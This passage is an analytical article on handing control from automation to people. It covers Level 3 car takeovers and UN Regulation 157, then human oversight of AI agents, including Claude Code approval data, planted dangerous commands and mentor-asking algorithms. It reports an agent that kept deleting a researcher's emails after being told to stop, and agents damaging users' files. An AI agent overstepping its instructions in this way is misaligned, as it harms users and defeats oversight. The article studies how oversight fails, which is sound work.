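The researchers also asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked, and turned the answers into a rule. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30. The resulting budgets were closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. But drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget might also have done better. Oddly, the rule gives a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds a total of 9.35 seconds, but one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40. The researchers calculated these adaptive budgets afterwards, so nobody has driven with them.

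Adding a buffer to the average takeover time also gives many drivers too little time. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept crashes below a preset rate. Older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, so their budget would be 4.33 + 4 = 8.33 seconds. If their takeover times follow the log-normal distribution used earlier, about 42% of them would have less than four seconds of buffer. Giving 95% of them the full buffer would require a budget of about 11.8 seconds.

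Very long time budgets also have drawbacks. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows, peak, and then slowly decline. They expect safety to stay high past the peak, but takeovers to become less efficient and less comfortable. The safety concern is that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Still, people sometimes want far more time than the peak might suggest. In an experiment by Yin and Pan, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

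A car can give extra notice only if it detects early enough that the driver will have to take over. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) limits extra notice to situations such as an upcoming motorway exit, roadworks or severe weather. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the automation has to respond by itself.

### What happens if nobody takes over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies that principle to the approval of Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), amendments adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

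The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. If the driver never responds, a car travelling at 130 km/h goes through the following sequence.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Issues the request, switches off any film or game on its screens and keeps driving | 0 m |
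| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit | 524 m |

After a severe failure, the car can start the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. While it is in control, it must also avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects roadworks 200 metres ahead will reach them in 5.5 seconds, so it can't carry on for ten seconds while it waits for the driver to respond. It must be able to slow down or stop without the driver's help.

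Under the regulation, a sleeping driver should end up in a stationary car, whereas in the simulator experiments the car usually drives into the obstacle if the driver does nothing. The safeguard is weaker for drivers who respond quickly but badly, because they can override the system at any time and lose its protection.

The effect on overall risk depends on both groups. Let q be the share of drivers who don't take over, and let h_s and h_t be the chances of harm when the car stops by itself and when a driver takes over. The chance of harm per request is then

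$$q\,h_s + (1-q)\,h_t$$

Suppose that 2.2% of drivers fail to respond within ten seconds, as in the earlier example, and that their cars then stop automatically. If one automatic stop in 100 and one takeover in 1,000 cause harm, automatic stops cause harm in 0.022% of handbacks and takeovers in 0.098%. Most of the harm would come from takeovers, even though each automatic stop is ten times as dangerous. These harm rates are invented, but they show why automatic stopping doesn't remove the need for a good handback.

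Stopping also has risks. The regulation lists the car's own lane as a possible stopping area, along with the hard shoulder and the emergency lane. On a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 83 would come up behind a stationary car in five minutes, and each would have to brake or change lanes. The rules for changing lanes during the manoeuvre are meant to help the car reach a safer place.

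Moving to the side can also increase the risk if the car's software misinterprets what has just happened. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

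### Where Level 3 cars stand in late 2026

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. But each country also has to allow the cars it covers under its own traffic law. S&P Global reports that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have adopted the version for speeds up to 130 km/h.

Germany has been the main market for Level 3 systems, but its manufacturers are pulling back from them. BMW and Mercedes-Benz charged €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that until recently worked only at up to 60 km/h, in good weather and on approved German motorways. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h. S&P Global says the systems also regularly switched themselves off, so owners often had to take back control. According to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, BMW has left Level 3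 out of the new 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz has left it out of the new S-Class, though Mercedes-Benz expects a new generation of its system in a few years.

In the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system on sale. It cost $2,500 a year and worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the company has paused it. A Mercedes-Benz spokesperson said customers got too little benefit from it. The carmaker Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

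Level 3 driving is still rare in Japan, where in 2021 Honda began leasing about 100 Legend saloons with a system for slow motorway traffic. China is moving towards wider use. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models for limited trials, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox at up to 80 km/h.

Crash reports from these cars don't establish how safe Level 3 handbacks are. American rules require manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. A few cars moving slowly through traffic jams could also go years without a serious crash even if their drivers took over badly.

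The reasons for the withdrawals are mainly commercial. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* puts the development cost of a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of a Level 2 system. It also cites the difficulty of keeping the car driving safely while the driver gets ready to take over. Manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas drivers remain responsible at Level 2.

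BMW and Mercedes-Benz are now concentrating on more capable Level 2 systems. BMW's system in the iX3 drives at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes by itself, and Mercedes-Benz's new one also works in cities. The market is therefore moving from systems that give drivers notice before handing back control to ones where drivers must notice for themselves when to take over. Better automation should make these takeovers rarer, but it is harder to stay alert for rarer failures. European rules require cars with these systems to monitor their drivers.

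### Answering the car's questions from a distance

While carmakers retreat from Level 3, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that robotaxis are advancing. These Level 4 cars have no human fallback on board, but many rely on remote assistance, SAE International's term for staff who give the car information or advice while the automation keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, someone steers from a distance, which brings back the problems of a handback and adds a delay in the video link.

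Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has staff who help its cars remotely, a service it calls fleet response. When a car needs help deciding how to proceed, for example around a blocked lane, it sends a question to a staff member, who can look through its cameras and answer or suggest a path. According to Waymo, the car stays in control and does not have to follow the advice.

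Remote assistance removes much of the difficulty of a takeover. The car detects the problem and carries out the response, so the person only has to understand the scene and choose what the car should do. If the car can wait somewhere safe, the person may have minutes instead of seconds. But the car requests help only when its software detects uncertainty. Uber's software in Tempe misjudged Herzberg's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote assistant to help.

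Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers, but these cover the whole service, so they can't show how much the remote staff contribute or how often the staff give wrong answers.

Staff numbers matter too. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4% of the time, and the company said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Suppose each of n cars independently needs help for a share p of the time, and s people are on duty. The chance that more cars need help than there are people to give it is

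$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 20 cars share one assistant and each independently needs help 3% of the time, the chance that more than one needs help at once is about 12%. With 200 cars and ten assistants, the ratio is the same, but the chance that more cars need help than there are assistants falls to about 4%, because the cars' needs usually average out in a larger group.

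That advantage disappears when many cars need help for the same reason. If p rose to 6% for all 200 cars, they would need 12 assistants on average, and a queue would build up because only ten are on duty. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo said the surge in requests caused a backlog, and some cars stood still in the road while waiting for an answer.

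## Do the findings hold when an AI agent hands work to a person?

When a Waymo car sends a remote assistant a question about a blocked lane, the assistant offers their judgement but does not drive the car. AI agents hand work to people in much the same way. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as editing files, sending emails or buying tickets. At some point it pauses and asks a person to approve an action, answer a question or finish the job. Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in use and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

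The best-documented example is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. By default, it requested approval for every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each request hands control back with notice and usually without a deadline. Agents also require unprompted takeovers, in which the person has to notice without help that the agent has gone wrong or that its finished work contains a mistake.

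### The four steps at a keyboard

An agent's request is easy to notice because the agent stops until someone answers. It is harder to notice when a request should be refused, because such requests are rare and each harmless request gives the person more reason to trust the next. The drivers on the Gothenburg test track had the same difficulty after 30 minutes of faultless automation.

It is hard for a person to understand what an agent has done when they have been doing something else, as is often the case. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. Most wanted to leave it running while they did other work, but the record of its actions was long and repetitive. One participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

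A software agent can attach an explanation to its request, and the person usually has time to read it, but the explanation helps only if it describes what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script may contain any command. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

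Choosing a response is simpler than it is for a driver. The person can allow the action, refuse it or ask a question, and refusing is often safe because the agent can wait. Carrying out the choice takes a click and no physical skill.

Taking over becomes urgent again when an agent's action is hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup, or when the agent is already doing damage. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

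A programming agent can also produce hundreds of approval prompts in a session, while a car may go months without a takeover request. In this respect, approving an agent's actions is more like handling an alarm flood than taking over a car.

### Anthropic's figures on approvals

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is little evidence of how carefully they read the requests, because if one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. Rejecting a plan may only mean wanting something changed, so the two rates don't measure the same thing, but the rejections do show that users don't approve everything by reflex.

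Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder), and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40% (Resilient Cyber, *The human in the loop illusion*). Anthropic interpreted the increase as growing trust but acknowledged that some users may simply be changing a default they dislike (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reproduced by The Greek Courier).

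Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, the rate was 5% for people with about ten sessions and 9% for experienced users. Experienced users may have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in, as a driver does under partial automation, or they may have given the agent harder work. Either way, the figures don't show how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

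To measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

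The testers had none of their own code at stake, so people working on real files would probably catch more. The fall from 17% to 5% fits a loss of attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". It may also have happened because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company built the check and commissioned the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. Even if reviewers had caught several times more than 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, they would still have missed many.

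### Independent experiments on supervising agents

Yan tested people who did not work in software, so the experiment complements Anthropic's. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

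One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Total time spent deciding | Unneeded actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
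| Model first, then participant | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least, mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask". Those rules sent the decisions back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the unneeded actions they saw. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

The 59.6% figure depends on what counts as a mistake. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and some of them may have wanted the call. Without that action, the group blocked 68% of the bad requests. Bad requests were also unusually common in the simulation, at seven of the 18 actions. People who see one bad request in 100 would probably do worse. On the other hand, no real money or messages were at risk, which could have made participants less careful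 than they would be at home.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the people checking the agent had more relevant skill. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

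The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages. The largest drop was at the second stage, which only 56% of attempts reached. About 87% of the remaining attempts passed each later stage. Most participants did check, but many reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. Similarly, most of the pilots with faulty instruments knew that something was wrong but couldn't work out what.

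Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code was correct at four or five out of five. Programming skill was a better predictor. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

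A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but automation complacency would produce this pattern.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. They found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. With 12 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate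 gain in accuracy.

### When the volume of work triples

Field evidence on this kind of supervision comes mostly from code review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

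The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its own, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39). There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per reviewer rose only about 11%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra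 work mostly got a quick approval or no human review.

An approval without comment can still follow careful reading. The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and problems that build up slowly. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

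*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests got no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by people. Reviewers may therefore examine a smaller share of AI-written changes but work harder on the ones they do examine.

### Which findings carry over

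The strongest reason to expect the older findings to hold is that people use agents to free up time for other work, and competing work makes them complacent. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

People can still fail to take over well when they have extra time. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground and the reactor at Three Mile Island was damaged even though the people in charge had time to act, because they trusted misleading signals. A programmer who concludes that code is correct because all the tests passed makes a similar mistake.

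There are also reasons for caution in applying these findings to AI agents. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so they get far more practice at handbacks than drivers do. They can also get feedback. In the experiment with hidden defects, participants fixed 28% of the defects before learning their results halfway through and 51% afterward, although practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain.

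Some of the carelessness in experiments may be reasonable too. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the stakes were high. People with serious work to protect also supervise in other ways, and an approval rate measures only a small part of their supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

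Weighing these arguments finding by finding gives a more useful answer than a general yes or no.

| Finding from cars, aircraft and plants | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People monitor worse when the automation usually works | Probably | Most people missed planted errors in both Anthropic's experiment and that of Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Trust delays the realisation that something is wrong | Probably | Programmers were confident in most of the cases they missed |
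| Too many signals exceed what a person can deal with | Probably | Detailed reviews per person barely rose when the load doubled |
| Skills fade without use | Plausible | Skilled programmers found more defects, but these studies did not test the same people over time |
| Takeover takes two or three seconds on average | No | The agent can usually wait, and reading a request is a different task |
| Steering takes 35 to 40 seconds to settle | No | Approving an action needs no physical control |
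| Crash rates and tabulated error probabilities | No | They depend on the task, the displays and the time available |

The findings that survive concern attention and trust, and they survive as directions rather than numbers.

### Algorithms that ask a mentor

Some researchers have designed agents that, when uncertain, ask a mentor to choose an action for them. The researchers have proved mathematically that this makes the agents safe under certain assumptions.

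Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers the most plausible explanations of how the world works and acts as if the worst of them were true, which makes it avoid anything new. It hands a decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking shrinks towards zero. They also prove, for a very broad class of events, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of disaster that has not happened before. The proof does not rule out the mentor causing such a disaster by choosing the wrong action when the agent asks.

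The agent is too demanding to compute in practice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a simpler algorithm and name a human driver who takes over from a robotic vehicle as an example of a mentor. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the chance of avoiding irreparable harm at step t when the situation is x and the action is y. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's choice in situation x. Over T steps, the agent falls short of its mentor by

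$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The first product is the chance that the mentor would have avoided a catastrophe for all T steps, and the second is the agent's chance of doing so. Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help both approach zero as T grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

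The 2024 proof assumes that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, that the mentor's answer in one situation would be nearly as good in similar ones, and that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. The mentor may make mistakes, and the proof guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

So the agent's safety depends on how good the mentor is, and the algorithm learns about the mentor only from the answers it gets. In a made-up example, an expert who is doing a job personally causes a catastrophe in one decision out of 10,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the same expert makes ten times as many catastrophic mistakes when an agent interrupts them with a question, the chance falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that matched the second figure would have a shortfall of zero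 and satisfy the guarantee, even though a catastrophe was more likely than not. The relevant error rate is therefore the mentor's rate when the agent asks, and a record of good work at other times doesn't establish it.

A wrong answer can also do more damage here than in an ordinary approval, because the algorithm reuses it in similar situations.

The assumption of a fixed policy is doubtful for people. A reviewer may refuse a command at nine in the morning and approve the same one after 50 other requests. Including the reviewer's tiredness in the description of the situation, x, would not be enough, because the formula compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. An agent that exhausted its mentor with questions would lower both products, so the shortfall would not include the harm.

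As the algorithm improves, the mentor gets fewer requests for help. This should reduce fatigue, but it also means the mentor has less recent practice and knows less about what the agent has been doing. None of these studies measured which effect is larger.

People may make better mentors than the approval experiments suggest, because the mentors in both theories choose an action themselves, while in most permission requests the person only approves or rejects the agent's choice. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. A designer could use this by having the agent ask "what should I do?" before it shows its own proposal, though this would mean more work for the person.

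### What a 60% catch rate lets through

A reviewer's error rate means little without the number of requests. As an illustration, suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day, one in 100 deserves a refusal, and the reviewer catches 60% of those. The number of bad requests that get through each day is

$$100 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.4$$

That is two bad requests getting through in a five-day week. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a week is about 87%. The 60% catch rate is close to what Yan's participants achieved when they decided on every action. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured, about 0.86 bad requests a day would get through, and at the 5% it measured late in long sessions, 0.95 would. With no reviewer, one a day would get through.

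How bad this is depends on the requests. Two unwanted edits a week may not matter if the file has a saved earlier version, but deleting a single customer database could. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that requests make the consequences clear and show whether the user can undo the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software should be careful about treating past approvals as permission for future actions.

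A manager could hardly spot a poor reviewer from the approval rate. If 1 request in 100 is bad and reviewers never refuse a good one, a reviewer who catches every bad request approves 99% of all requests, one who catches 60% of the bad ones approves 99.4%, and one who catches none approves 100%. Planting known bad requests, as Anthropic did, is a much better test.

Reducing the number of requests helps only if the reviewer then does better by enough to make up for what the filter misses. Suppose software approves the routine requests and wrongly lets through a share m of the bad ones. If the reviewer catches a share c of the rest, the combined system beats the original reviewer when

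$$(1 - m)\,c > 0.60$$

If the filter misses 10% of the bad requests, the reviewer has to catch more than 67% of the rest. There is little evidence that people improve this much. Yan's participants who had a model as a filter received ten requests instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight. They still blocked slightly fewer unneeded actions, even though the filter had passed all of them on. But 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so a filter could help more over a full working day.

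It also matters which cases the agent passes on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.
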